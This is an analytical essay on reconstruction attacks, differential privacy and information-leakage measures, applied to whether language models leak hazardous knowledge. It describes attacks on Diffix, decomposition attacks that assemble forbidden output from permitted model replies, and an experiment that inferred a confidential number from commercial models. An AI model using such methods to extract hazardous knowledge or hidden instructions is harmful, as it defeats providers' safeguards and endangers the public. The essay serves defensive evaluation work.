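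*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* gives histograms and threshold queries as examples of common statistics that a keeper can release with differential privacy and errors much smaller than √*n*. A histogram puts each record in one bin, so changing a record affects very few of the counts, and a little noise in each count can hide the change. Threshold queries count the records below some value, and they are running totals like the ones above.

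Repetition doesn't help the adversary much either. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues point out that when some answers follow from others, a keeper can add noise to a few and calculate the rest from them. Suppose the pottery's expert chooses approximate totals for six classes of ingredient and calculates every later answer from those. A thousand questions about combinations of the six classes would reveal no more than the six totals. A limit on the number of questions would therefore be a crude safeguard, because a hundred well-spread questions may do more harm than a thousand repetitive ones.

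### The attack on Diffix

Diffix was a commercial system that answered an unlimited number of statistical questions about a private database. Its maker, Aircloak, ran a bounty programme from December 2017 to May 2018 with prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim entered and described their result in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*.

Diffix defended against the obvious attacks by hiding small counts and restricting its query language. It also tied its noise to the query and the records involved, so repeating or rewording a question would not average the noise away. According to *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues, 2020), the main obstacle to a reconstruction attack was that Diffix added another layer of noise for every condition in a query. Naming the members of a random group one by one takes many conditions,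 so the noise would grow to the order of √*n*.

Cohen and Nissim needed a short way to specify a fairly random group of clients, so they used the clients' identification numbers. A typical query multiplied each number by a prime, raised the product to a fractional power, and included the client if a chosen digit of the result was below five. They varied the primes, powers and digits to produce 3,500 different queries. Each query counted the loans in its group that had a particular status, and Diffix added noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the count.

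They attacked four sets of loans from a real Czech bank, containing 73, 110, 130 and 142 records. In a reanalysis of the data from the challenge, their linear program gave the correct answer for all 455 loans. The attack succeeded even though Dinur and Nissim's theorem, as worded, did not cover Diffix's errors, which followed a bell curve and so had no strict upper limit.

They also simulated the attack on a database of 100 bits, the same size as the glaze recipe. With a noise standard deviation of 4, the mean accuracy over ten runs passed 95% at 1,150 queries and 99% at 2,050. With 2,550 queries, the mean accuracy fell below 99% when the standard deviation reached 5 and below 95% when it reached 7. A personal laptop solved each linear program in under four seconds.

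These results are consistent with the earlier finding that errors of up to 5 can protect much of a 100-bit secret, because that finding concerned a keeper who plans her errors together to support a false candidate. The simulated errors were random and independent, so they increasingly cancelled out as the number of different questions grew. An expert whose mistakes are honest and independent therefore protects the secret much less than one who plans equally large mistakes together.

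In the attack on Diffix, the attackers already knew which client numbers were in the database. In a separate simulation, Cohen and Nissim tried to infer the client numbers as well. Out of 100 possible numbers, 12 were present, and the attack found 11 of them with no false alarms.

Aircloak responded by forbidding mathematical functions on columns that mostly identify single users. In 2020, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got around the new rule in a second bounty programme, using a database of taxi rides. According to *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*, they generated their groups from the latitude where each ride began, which the system didn't treat as identifying. They were over 95% accurate in recovering whether passengers had paid by cash or card. They also reconstructed social security numbers one digit at a time, getting about 90% of the complete numbers right.

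Aircloak then banned the kind of arithmetic that both attacks had used. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* warns that this doesn't rule out other ways of generating suitable groups. Each fix removed one way of phrasing the questions, but Diffix could still answer many questions accurately.

### What a random half can protect

A keeper who deletes a random half of her records can still give useful answers by doubling every count from the remaining records. If she starts with 10,000 records, she can answer 1,000 questions with less than a 1% chance that any answer is off by more than 5% of the original total. With 100,000 records, she can answer 10⁵⁰ questions with an even smaller chance of such an error. This assumes that people choose their questions before seeing any answers. Someone who has worked out which records survived can ask about exactly those records and get a count twice the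 true one.

Sampling works much less well for a short secret. If the glaze contains 40 of the 100 items, the expert's answer for the whole list would typically be off by about 6, more than 5% of *n*. For databases of people, *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* gives membership inference as an example of an attack that still works against errors above √*n*. It tests whether a particular person's record is in the data, without rebuilding the rest.

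The deleted half is safe because the keeper no longer has it, which is also the idea behind deleting hazardous knowledge from a model.

### When several databases fit the same answers

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* objects that a reconstruction may not be unique. This objection is stronger for some sets of questions than for others. Many databases may fit the same published statistics, and how much this protects the secret depends on how different those databases are.

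If the theorem's conditions hold, a huge number of candidate databases may fit the answers, but they are all nearly the same, so the adversary can pick any of them and get almost every bit right.

The objection is much stronger when the questions are too few or too alike. If a rival learns only that a glaze uses either item 1 or item 2, and either item 3 or item 4, four recipes fit, and some of them have no ingredient in common. More computing power won't help him choose between them. A fixed set of published tables may leave the same ambiguity, as may a long conversation about the same few totals. The theorem doesn't apply in those cases because the query matrix doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

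The same paper also notes that, in machine learning, an attacker without the original data may be unable to tell whether a reconstruction is correct. A similar difficulty arose with Diffix. When Cohen and Nissim first analysed their fourth set of loans, using a slightly different linear program, they got only 75% of the records right, and adding more queries made the result worse. They eventually traced the problem to calculations that needed more numerical precision than Diffix seemed to support, and leaving out the affected queries raised the accuracy to 100%. They could measure the failure because Aircloak had given them a complete copy of the data, which a real attacker would not have had.

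## Checking whether hazardous knowledge meets the conditions

Diffix answered counting questions about a table of records, so it was a natural target for a reconstruction attack. A language model has no table of dangerous facts, and people rarely ask it for counts.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a knowledgeable user can build a forbidden output from permitted ones. A filter that inspects each output separately can't prevent this, because it has no access to the other parts or to the user's plan for joining them. Glukhov and three of those co-authors developed the argument in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (ICLR 2025), which compares model safety with data privacy as it was before differential privacy. Data holders used to remove names and other identifiers from a dataset and assume that nobody could then identify the people in it, but attackers could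 do so by combining several pieces of data.

The comparison is an analogy. The 2025 paper doesn't cite Dinur and Nissim. Its framework measures how far a set of answers raises an adversary's belief in a forbidden answer, and its theorems are about how much a defence may leak, whereas Dinur and Nissim proved that an attack succeeds. Anyone who wants to draw the stronger conclusion about hazardous knowledge has to check separately whether that knowledge meets the conditions of the database theorem.

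### The conditions, one at a time

| Condition | Medical database | Glaze | Laboratory know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret is fixed and has separable parts | One diagnosis per patient | 100 items from a known list | Some choices are separable, others depend on each other |
| The asker knows how each answer depends on the parts | He knows which patients a question covers | He knows which items are metal oxides | Sometimes true of totals, rarely of explanations |
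| Errors are small compared with √*n* | Depends on the keeper | Errors well below ten | Unclear, because nobody knows *n* and many errors aren't numerical |
| The asker gets enough answers | On the order of one per patient | Hundreds or thousands | Likely, unless the provider sets a limit |

**Separable parts.** *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* describes a version of the attack in which the secret is a selection from a public list, and the adversary works out which entries were selected. The glaze has this form. But a potter who has never heard of an additive doesn't have it on his list, so he can't recover the bit that records whether the glaze contains it.

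The order of the steps can also be written as a string of bits. Ten firing steps form 45 pairs, and for each pair the rival can ask which step comes first. The 45 bits constrain one another, because if step A comes before B and B comes before C, then A must come before C. These constraints only help the rival, since the theorem holds for every possible string and he can rule out the strings that describe impossible orders.

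Choices that depend on each other are harder to handle. The right peak temperature may depend on which flux (a material that lowers the melting point) the potter uses, so "Is 1,240 degrees right?" has no answer until he chooses a flux. He could define one bit for each combination of choices, but ten yes/no choices that all interact would require 1,024 bits.

The adversary also has an advantage that the theorem doesn't account for. A database has only one true set of contents, but several recipes might produce the same glaze, so the rival doesn't need the pottery's own recipe if another one works.

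**A known link between answers and parts.** An attacker who picks out patients by age or postcode must already know those details. Similarly, a rival who hears that the glaze uses 12 metal oxides must know which of the 100 items are metal oxides. If he and the expert classify two materials differently, an exact answer could be off by two under his classification. Such misunderstandings add to *E*.

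"Is it a fussy glaze to fire?" is less useful to the rival, because he doesn't know how fussiness depends on the 100 items and can't turn the answer into an inequality. If he knew enough chemistry to predict which candidate recipes were fussy, he could rule out some of them, but he would already be an expert. Dinur and Nissim's guarantees still wouldn't apply, because they cover only sums.

Explanations can leak hazardous knowledge in a way the theorem doesn't cover. The pottery's expert can explain why glazes crack without revealing anything about the recipe, because the explanation is the same for every recipe. But hazardous knowledge is less arbitrary than a trade secret. It follows from facts of chemistry or biology, so an asker can reason from a good general explanation to narrow down what would work.

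**Small errors.** Some vague answers fit the theorem well. If the expert says "a handful of oxides" and the rival takes that to mean three to seven, he can treat it as five with an error of at most two. He can also cope with an occasional answer about the wrong glaze, since the attack by Dwork and colleagues works even when a fair fraction of the answers are wildly wrong.

Suppose a chatbot's training data wrongly claimed that the glaze contains tin, and all its answers agreed with that claim. The attack would then recover a recipe with tin in it. A consistent mistake like this doesn't defeat an attack on a database, because the attacker wants the keeper's records, whether or not they are true. But an adversary who asks a language model about chemistry wants to know what is true.

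On the other hand, facts about the world are the same for everyone, so an attacker can check an answer against a book or another model, whereas a hospital's records may exist in only one place. Comparing models helps less if they learned the same mistake from the same texts.

Asking enough questions is probably the easiest condition to meet. A patient person could ask a few hundred in a month, and a short program could ask them in an afternoon. The questions must also be varied enough, and those in an ordinary conversation about one topic may not be.

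### Asking directly and asking around

If the expert will say whether the glaze contains each item a rival names, the rival can learn the recipe by asking 100 questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* mentions such questions but sets them aside because exact answers to them are clearly revealing.

Much of the argument in *LLM Censorship* concerns this easy kind of recovery, in which the model gives each part because each part is harmless, and the user puts them together. It is harder to know which parts to ask for and how they fit, so Glukhov and colleagues concede that their attack may not always be viable. For example, a model that will output any letter of the alphabet doesn't help anyone obtain a forbidden text, because a user who could put the letters in the right order would already know the text.

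The theorem is useful when the expert refuses to discuss single items but answers related questions, which is the pottery's actual rule and seems a sensible one. Yet if her totals are never off by more than 1, about 500 random questions leave the rival with fewer than 20 items wrong. He would learn nothing by asking about single items with the same permitted error, because she could answer "0" every time and never be off by more than 1.

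Real subjects are likely to mix ordinary and hazardous knowledge. Many steps in a hazardous procedure may be techniques that any textbook teaches, and a careful provider would refuse to discuss only the rest. Suppose the expert talks freely about 90 of the items and refuses to discuss the other ten. The rival can subtract the 90 from any total, so for him *n* is 10.

The theorem guarantees much less for a secret this short. If he asks about every group of the ten and her errors never exceed 1, he may still get as many as four of the ten wrong, which leaves 386 of the 1,024 possible recipes. If her answers are exact, he can find all ten with at most ten questions. Between these two cases, the pottery's safety depends mostly on how hard it is to try out a few hundred recipes.

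*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave eight leading commercial models a number to keep confidential, asked only for harmless outputs, and tried to infer the digits. They recovered the full four-digit number in 82% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the models resisted the attack, which never did better than chance against them for numbers longer than four digits.

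The result shows that a model can decline to state a secret and still reveal it in answers about something else. The method differed from Dinur and Nissim's attack, because nobody asked for sums of digits. The number was also part of the model's instructions, whereas a model's hazardous knowledge comes from its training.

### Why differential privacy's remedy doesn't carry over

Differential privacy lets database keepers answer questions while limiting the harm to each person in the database. It doesn't solve the problem of hazardous knowledge, because the information that needs protecting there isn't about individual people.

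In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet this standard in general. They give the example of someone who knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can't work out her exact height from this fact alone, but can once a database supplies the average.

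This can happen even if Gross isn't in the database, so deleting her record wouldn't help. Differential privacy therefore guarantees only that her own record will hardly affect the answers. The database still publishes the average height of Lithuanian women, because its purpose is to provide such statistics.

Hazardous knowledge resembles the average height. Imagine that 10,000 potters contribute their firing notes to a database, and thousands of the notes show that a certain combination of additives produces a famous blue. Differential privacy would hide whether any particular potter had contributed, but would still let the database report quite accurately that the combination makes the blue.

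*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* concludes that attacks that infer a general property of a model's training data pose no significant privacy risk, because they don't expose any individual. The paper doesn't discuss dangerous knowledge, where the general property can itself be the secret. The pottery, for example, would lose everything it wanted to protect if an attack inferred how to make the blue.

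Differential privacy also protects small groups, but the protection weakens as the group grows. Dwork and Naor note that the data of *c* people can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(ε*c*), where a smaller ε means a stricter guarantee. If ε is 0.1, that limit is 1.1 for one person, 2.7 for ten people and about 22,000 for a hundred. They expect this, since the aim is to disclose information about large groups. Training a model with differential privacy could therefore hide a dangerous fact that appeared in one or two documents, but not one that hundreds of documents support.

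A keeper could instead treat the whole recipe as one person's record, so the answers would have to be almost as likely under any other recipe. With ε at 0.1, a standard method of adding noise gives a count a typical error of 10 if it has to hide one item and 1,000 if it has to hide all of them, while the true count can only be between 0 and 100.

### When the parts give each other away

Hiding one item at a time would allow more accurate answers, but the other items may reveal it. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a medical database covering an infectious disease. If one patient infected her relatives, deleting her record leaves theirs, which are strong evidence about her. Since one contagious person could affect everybody, the only safe comparison is with an empty database, but answers that would be nearly the same if the database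 were empty are useless.

More generally, Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011) that no method can give useful answers and also guarantee privacy without some assumption about how the data arose. Useful answers reliably distinguish some possible databases from others, and without such an assumption, the secret might be correlated with that distinction.

Suppose the expert's answers reliably show whether a glaze has more than 30 items. In one region, by tradition, every glaze with more than 30 contains copper and no simpler glaze does. Anyone who knows the tradition can then tell whether the glaze contains copper, although nobody asked about copper. The pottery can call its answers safe only if it assumes no such tradition exists. That assumption would be rash in chemistry, because chemists study regularities of this kind.

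Some privacy definitions are designed for keepers who want to hide something other than a person. In *Attribute Privacy*, Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) consider a hospital that wants to conceal its overall mortality rate rather than the presence of any patient. They build on the Pufferfish framework, which lets the keeper choose what counts as private and account for how the data arose (*Pufferfish Privacy*, 2022). The guarantee might be that no answer changes the odds that the glaze contains copper by more than a factor of e^ε.

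These definitions fit hazardous knowledge better than differential privacy does, but the keeper must list the facts to protect and describe what an adversary might already believe. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) reduces this burden by requiring known distributions only for the sensitive properties, not for every attribute. Even so, if the glaze fires as it does because of copper, the keeper has to give worse answers about firing to hide the copper.

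Bai and colleagues also found that such a guarantee can fail when the keeper answers twice. In a glaze version of their example, the expert wants to hide whether the glaze contains copper. She shows two complete recipes, the real one and a decoy drawn at random from plausible recipes of the opposite kind, and always puts the copper recipe on the left. The pair is equally likely whether or not the real glaze contains copper, so a rival who sees it learns nothing about copper, and the measured leakage is zero.

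He then asks again. She draws a new decoy, and the recipe that appears both times is almost certainly the real one.

Bai and colleagues call their examples pathological, but nothing in the original definition rules them out. They prove that a keeper who wants leakage to add up predictably must also satisfy inequalities of the kind that define differential privacy. Their method adapts existing differentially private algorithms to allow for correlations, and was significantly more accurate than earlier work on Markov chains, sequences in which each entry depends directly only on the one before. A recipe in which every ingredient affects every other would suit this method much less well, because hiding one ingredient would come close to hiding all of them.

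Dwork and Naor observe that encryption can hide a message from an eavesdropper and still be useful because only the recipient has the key, but that a database has no such key, and its user and its adversary "are one and the same". This applies directly to language models. A student and a rival who type the same question into a chatbot get the same answer, so an error large enough to mislead the rival also misleads the student.

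### Public knowledge and practised hands

Much of the knowledge in any dual-use domain is already in libraries. If a magazine has published 60 of the 100 items in the glaze, a rival who recovers those 60 from the expert gains nothing except perhaps time. The theorem still counts them, because it has no baseline for what the adversary already knew. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* accounts for prior knowledge by comparing an adversary's belief in the forbidden answer before and after the questions.

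So a warning based only on the theorem may overstate what the model reveals, because public sources leave less for it to leak. But public sources can also make the rest easier to get. The rival can subtract the items published in the magazine from every total, which helps him work out the other 40, and the remark about Terry Gross shows how a fact that is harmless by itself can complete an inference.

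Some knowledge is a skill that people can't fully describe. An experienced potter can feel when a glaze is thick enough but may be unable to put it into words. No secret bit corresponds to that feeling, so a reconstruction attack can't recover it, and a rival with the complete recipe might still ruin the bowls.

How reassuring this is depends on the rival. A skilled potter lacks only the recipe, but a beginner also lacks skill, and a model might help him practise by explaining what went wrong with each bowl. Researchers have run a laboratory trial with novices to examine whether that kind of help makes much difference.

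### Forty-five steps out of fifty

Recovering 90% of a medical database exposes most of the patients in it, but a rival who recovers 90% of a procedure may still not have a version that works.

Suppose the pottery's firing procedure consists of 50 yes/no choices, and the rival has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. On average he gets 45 right, but the chance that he gets all 50 right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. To have an even chance of getting the whole procedure right, he would need a 98.6% chance of getting each choice right.

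Blatant non-privacy doesn't guarantee that the adversary has the complete secret, because it allows a vanishing share of the bits to be wrong. If a secret has 10,000 bits and the adversary gets 99.9% of them right, ten are still wrong. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* has a smaller example. An attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro got 41% of the digits of an eight-digit number right, against 10% for guessing. If the digits were independent, the attack would get the complete number about once in 1,250 attempts.

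The 0.5% figure assumes that mistakes are independent and that any mistake spoils the glaze, and both assumptions may be wrong. Mistakes often occur together, because someone who misunderstands one step tends to misunderstand related ones. With the same 90% accuracy on each step, the chance of a perfect procedure could be anywhere from zero to 90%, depending on how the mistakes cluster. Some mistakes may also be harmless. If half of the steps can go wrong without spoiling the glaze, the chance of success rises to about 7%.

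More importantly, the rival can keep trying after his first attempt. Suppose exactly five of his 50 steps are wrong, and he can only test a correction by firing the kiln and checking the finished glaze. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose which five steps to change, so trying them all at one firing a day would take 5,800 years. If software could run the test, as it can with a password, the same search might take seconds. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* states that exhaustive search becomes infeasible for a computer at around 64 bits, and 2.1 million possibilities are only about 21 bits.

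Even with a kiln, the search becomes practical if he can check his work along the way. Suppose the procedure has ten stages of five steps each, and he can tell at the end of each stage whether he got it right. If he tries the most likely corrections first, he needs about three attempts per stage on average. The whole procedure takes around 30 attempts, or about a month at one a day, compared with millions when he could judge only the finished glaze.

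The objection that one wrong step ruins everything is therefore strongest for hazards where tests are slow, expensive or dangerous to the person running them, and where a failure gives no clue to its cause. So an answer that helps someone interpret a failed attempt could be worth more to them than several more totals.

Background knowledge can repair mistakes without any tests at all. Take seven of the items, and suppose potters know that any glaze of this type uses an even number from each of these groups:

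- A: items 1, 3, 5 and 7
- B: items 2, 3, 6 and 7
- C: items 4, 5, 6 and 7

These rules alone leave 16 possible combinations of the seven items. Suppose the rival has reconstructed all seven and made one mistake, at item 6. When he checks his version against the rules, groups B and C come out odd and group A comes out even. Item 6 is the only item in B and C but not in A, so he knows which one to change. A mistake at any of the other six would produce its own pattern.

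Dwork and Naor used error correction, a technique for fixing errors in data transmission, to prove that an adversary can recover a secret exactly from approximately right answers and a suitable piece of helper information. The helper information is practically useless to anyone who hasn't seen the answers. Dwork and Naor admit that their adversary is arguably contrived because they construct the helper information from the database.

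The rules of glaze chemistry would reveal only some of a rival's mistakes, because they weren't designed to correct them. For example, a rival could use the rule that every glaze needs a flux to reject a candidate recipe without one, but the rule wouldn't show which flux was missing. The rival can look up such rules in any textbook, so the pottery's expert can't keep them secret by choosing her words carefully.

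## Measuring leakage and adding it up

Dinur and Nissim's theorem does not account for what the adversary already knew, so an evaluator needs a different measure to determine what a model's answers added to that knowledge. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* provides one for "inferential adversaries", its term for those who want to learn a forbidden answer whether or not the model ever states it.

### Impermissible information leakage

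Suppose a glaze gets its colour from one of four metals, and the pottery wants to hide that the metal is copper. A rival who knows nothing else gives each metal a 25% chance. After talking to the expert, he is 90% sure it's copper.

Impermissible information leakage is his final belief in the forbidden answer, multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of his final belief to his initial belief. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits:

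0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 0.9 × 1.85 ≈ 1.66 bits

If he had become certain, the leakage would have been 2 bits, the most possible from a starting belief of 25%. If the answers had misled him and his belief had fallen to 10%, the leakage would have been negative.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* multiplies the logarithm by the adversary's final belief instead of using the logarithm alone, a simpler measure that statisticians call pointwise mutual information. The paper justifies this with two examples. One adversary's belief in the forbidden answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and another's rises from 0.001 to 0.009. Both beliefs grow ninefold, so the logarithm is 3.17 bits in both cases. But the first adversary is now nearly sure of the answer, while the second still thinks it is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying by the final belief gives 2.85 bits for the first and 0.03 for the second.

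Even with this weighting, the score measures what the answers contributed, not how dangerous the rival has become. A rival who goes from 1% to 40% scores 2.13 bits, more than the one who went from 25% to 90%. A rival who goes from 90% to 99% scores only 0.14 bits. Anyone worried about a particular rival should therefore look at his final belief as well.

A question can also have several forbidden answers, such as different recipes that all produce the same blue. The leakage is then the sum over all of them.

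### How it differs from mutual information

Mutual information is the standard measure of how much a set of answers reveals about a secret. It sums the same terms as impermissible information leakage, but over every possible answer, not just the forbidden ones.

Suppose the expert's replies convince the rival that the metal is cobalt. The formula for mutual information gives 2 bits, the same as if he had become certain of copper, but the leakage is zero because cobalt isn't a forbidden answer. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* justifies the new measure on the grounds that a provider doesn't mind if an adversary becomes confident in a harmless answer, whereas a limit on mutual information would treat that as a failure.

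When a model's replies are partly random, both measures average over the replies it might give, which can hide a rare but disastrous leak. Suppose the expert says nothing useful in 99 conversations out of 100 and names copper in the other. The average leakage is 0.02 bits, about the same as if every rival's belief had risen from 25% to just over 26%.

### Setting a limit

A provider can try to keep the leakage below a chosen limit by changing or withholding some of the model's replies. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* uses the term "(*k*, ε) information censorship mechanism" for a method that succeeds, where *k* is the number of replies the adversary gets and ε is the largest average leakage allowed over all of them, in bits. (This ε is not the one in differential privacy.) One such mechanism withholds replies at random.

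The limit has to hold for whichever *k* questions leak the most and for every adversary whose initial beliefs are in a set that the provider specifies beforehand.

Under the same limit, how confident an adversary can become depends on how confident they were at the start. With ε at 0.5 bits, an adversary who starts at 25% can reach 50%, while one who starts at 0.1% can reach only about 8%.

Nobody can check every set of *k* questions. With 1,000 possible questions, there are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten. It is much easier to limit the leakage of each reply and then work out how much several replies could leak together. The per-reply limit can't depend on what the adversary asked earlier, because he can start a new conversation whenever he likes.

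### Adding up several answers

According to the paper's composition theorem, if each reply leaks at most ε, *k* replies leak at most *k*ε plus a term for the dependence between them. Even without that term, a provider would have to limit each reply to 0.005 bits to keep the total over 100 replies below 0.5 bits. A leak of 0.005 bits is only enough to raise a belief from 25% to about 25.3%.

The dependence term is there because two replies together can reveal what neither reveals alone. Suppose the secret is whether a pottery's blue glaze contains copper, and a rival thinks the chance is 50%. The expert tells him that either both the blue glaze and the green glaze contain copper or neither does. He knows nothing about the green glaze, so he still thinks the chance is 50%. In a separate conversation, she mentions that the green glaze contains copper. That remark alone wouldn't have told him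 anything about the blue glaze, but with both replies he can be certain that it contains copper, so together they leak one bit even though each alone leaks zero.

The term measures how much the replies reveal about each other to someone who already knows the forbidden answer. Anyone who knows that the blue glaze contains copper can work out either of the expert's remarks from the other, so here the term is one bit.

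The term is zero if the forbidden answer determines every reply. It is also zero if the only other influence on each reply is its own independent random error, as when the secret is the entire database and its keeper adds fresh noise to each count.

Replies about one connected subject often meet neither condition, because they also depend on facts outside the forbidden answer, such as the contents of the green glaze. The expert who paired the real recipe with a new decoy each time had the same problem, because the real recipe appeared in every reply. A language model's errors may also depend on each other, since an error in one textbook can affect many replies.

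The provider could remove the term by treating everything the replies have in common as part of the secret. But then the secret would include most of glaze chemistry, and nearly any useful reply would leak some of it.

The term can also make the total leakage look worse than it is. If the expert gives the same randomly altered count every time someone repeats a question, her replies depend on each other completely, but the repeats reveal nothing new.

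### A gap in the theorem

The composition theorem fails in a simple case. Suppose the rival has narrowed the metal down to copper, iron or cobalt, and thinks each is equally likely. The expert will say whether it is iron and whether it is cobalt, but will answer no other question. The rival asks both questions and hears "no" twice, which leaves only copper.

Either "no" alone would raise his belief in copper from a third to a half, a leakage of 0.29 bits. Together they make him certain, a leakage of 1.58 bits. The metal completely determines both replies, so the dependence term is zero and the theorem's bound is only 0.58 bits. The problem remains after averaging over the three possible metals, because the average leakage is about 0.20 bits for one reply and 0.53 for two, more than double the leakage from one.

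The last step of the proof in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* contains a mistake. It sums terms over all possible answers, whereas leakage includes only the forbidden ones. The step is valid for mutual information, so the theorem holds if mutual information replaces leakage throughout.

A provider can still get a guarantee this way, because average leakage never exceeds mutual information. If the mutual information of each reply is at most ε, the total leakage is at most *k*ε plus the dependence term. However, the provider must also limit what the replies reveal about harmless answers, a restriction the new measure was designed to avoid. This is necessary because, as in the example, a rival can identify copper entirely from facts about iron and cobalt.

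### How many questions an adversary needs

The same kind of accounting gives the minimum number of questions an adversary must ask to learn the whole secret. This bound relies on Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the chance of a wrong guess to the information available. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* doesn't use this bound, but a short argument proves it.

Suppose all 2¹⁰⁰ recipes for the glaze are equally likely, so the rival starts with 100 bits of uncertainty. He asks his questions, then names a recipe and has a 90% chance of being right. The uncertainty that remains has two parts:

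- Whether he is right is a yes/no matter, so it accounts for at most 1 bit.
- If he is wrong, up to 100 bits remain. This happens 10% of the time, so it adds at most 10 bits on average.

At most 11 bits remain, so the replies must have supplied at least 89 bits. If each reply supplies at most 0.1 bits, he needs at least 890 replies.

In general, if there are *K* equally likely secrets, the adversary accepts a chance *p* of failure, and each reply supplies at most *I* bits, the number of questions is at least

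((1 − *p*) × log₂*K* − 1) ÷ *I*

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) explains that the chance of error can be small only if the information revealed is close to the initial uncertainty. It adds that versions of the inequality exist for an adversary who accepts an approximate answer.

Being satisfied with less makes a large difference. About 10²¹ recipes differ from the true one in at most 20 places, so a rival who only wants to get within 20 can leave around 69 bits of uncertainty unresolved. The same argument then gives these minimums, all for a 90% chance of success:

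| What the rival wants | Bits the replies must supply | Questions at 0.1 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 items right | 89 | 890 |
| At least 80 of the 100 right | 27 | 267 |
| The last 10 items, when he already knows 90 | 8 | 80 |

The limit of 0.1 bits has to hold however much the rival already knows. A beginner who asks "Is it exactly this recipe?" learns almost nothing, because the answer is practically certain to be no, but someone who has narrowed the possibilities to two learns a full bit. A provider who measures leakage only for beginners could therefore set the minimum much too high.

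Fano's inequality limits what attackers can do, whereas Dinur and Nissim described attacks that work. If the 0.1-bit limit is right, no rival can have a 90% chance of getting the full recipe from 800 replies, even with a method nobody has thought of. But the inequality doesn't imply that 890 replies, or any other number, would be enough. For example, a rival who asks only for running totals may never recover the recipe if the expert's errors can reach 1.

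If the bits are random, an exact count over half of the items gives slightly less than 4 bits of information, so a rival who asks only such questions needs at least 23 of them. The rival could ask that many in one afternoon, but it would take an attack to show whether 23 are enough.

### A claimed minimum for any secret

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a simpler formula. They claim that an attacker who accepts a chance *p* of failure (ε in the paper) needs at least log₂(1/*p*) ÷ *I* queries, whatever the secret is. It could be a model's hidden instructions, for example, or just whether an attack on the model will succeed. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?*, an article from their university, MBZUAI, presents the formula as a way to predict that minimum.

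The formula can't be right for every secret. Suppose the secret is whether the glaze contains copper, both answers are equally likely, and the expert tells the truth. Her reply supplies one bit, and the rival needs only one question to be certain. But the formula gives seven questions if he accepts a 1% chance of failure, and that number grows without limit as the accepted chance approaches zero.

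Adding a little noise doesn't fix the formula. If the expert tells the truth 99.9% of the time, one question leaves less than a 1% chance of error, but the formula still calls for seven.

The formula also fails when each reply reveals very little. Suppose each of her replies is independently right 60% of the time, and so supplies about 0.029 bits. For a 10% chance of failure, the formula gives a minimum of 115 questions, but 41 are enough if the rival goes with the majority answer.

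The error in the proof is a reversed inequality. Fano's inequality implies that the information gained is at least the initial uncertainty minus the remaining uncertainty. Kaneko and Baldwin show that the remaining uncertainty is less than log₂(1/*p*), then conclude that the information gained must be more than log₂(1/*p*), which doesn't follow. A yes/no secret has at most one bit of uncertainty, so no attacker needs more than one bit about it. In the 60% example, the correct calculation gives a minimum of 19 questions.

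Their separate formula for *K* possible secrets, which gives the figure of 890, rests on the standard inequality and assumes that the replies are independent once the secret is known. They then simplify it to log₂(1/*p*) ÷ *I* for large enough *K*. The simplified bound is valid but much weaker, lowering the minimum for the 100-bit recipe from 890 to 34.

### What the formula does show

*Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) gives the same number the opposite meaning. It proves that log₂(1/*p*) divided by the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the number of independent observations that is *enough* to tell which of two equally likely sources produced them. The divergence measures how different the two sources are, and for an evenly balanced yes/no secret it equals the mutual information.

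So in the 60% example, 115 questions are guaranteed to be enough for a rival who makes the best use of the replies. A provider who mistook 115 for the minimum might allow 100 questions and think the secret was safe, even though 41 would be enough to reveal it.

Kaneko and Baldwin have better support for their claim that the number of questions grows in inverse proportion to the leakage. When each reply reveals little about a yes/no secret, halving the leakage roughly doubles the number of questions an attacker needs. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) notes that this number depends, up to constant factors, on the Hellinger divergence, another measure of the difference between two sources. The two divergences are nearly proportional when the sources are similar.

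The attacker also has to combine the replies well. Suppose one reply in 100 states whether the glaze contains copper, and the rest are coin flips that the rival can recognise as worthless. The average reply supplies 0.01 bits. For a 90% chance of being right, he needs 161 replies if he waits for a plain statement and guesses when none comes, but about 16,400 if he counts every reply as one vote. Richter and colleagues' guarantee for majority voting reflects this loss, because the number of replies it gives as sufficient grows with the inverse *square* of the divergence.

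### What the evaluator has to specify first

All these calculations start from a list of possible secrets and the adversary's initial beliefs about them. The leakage measure also requires the evaluator to specify which answers are forbidden.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* makes leakage easier to measure by using multiple-choice questions and treating the one correct answer to each as forbidden. The adversary is a language model, and the probabilities it assigns to the options represent its beliefs. But a person asking in ordinary language has no fixed set of options, and nobody can directly observe the probabilities they assign to possible answers.

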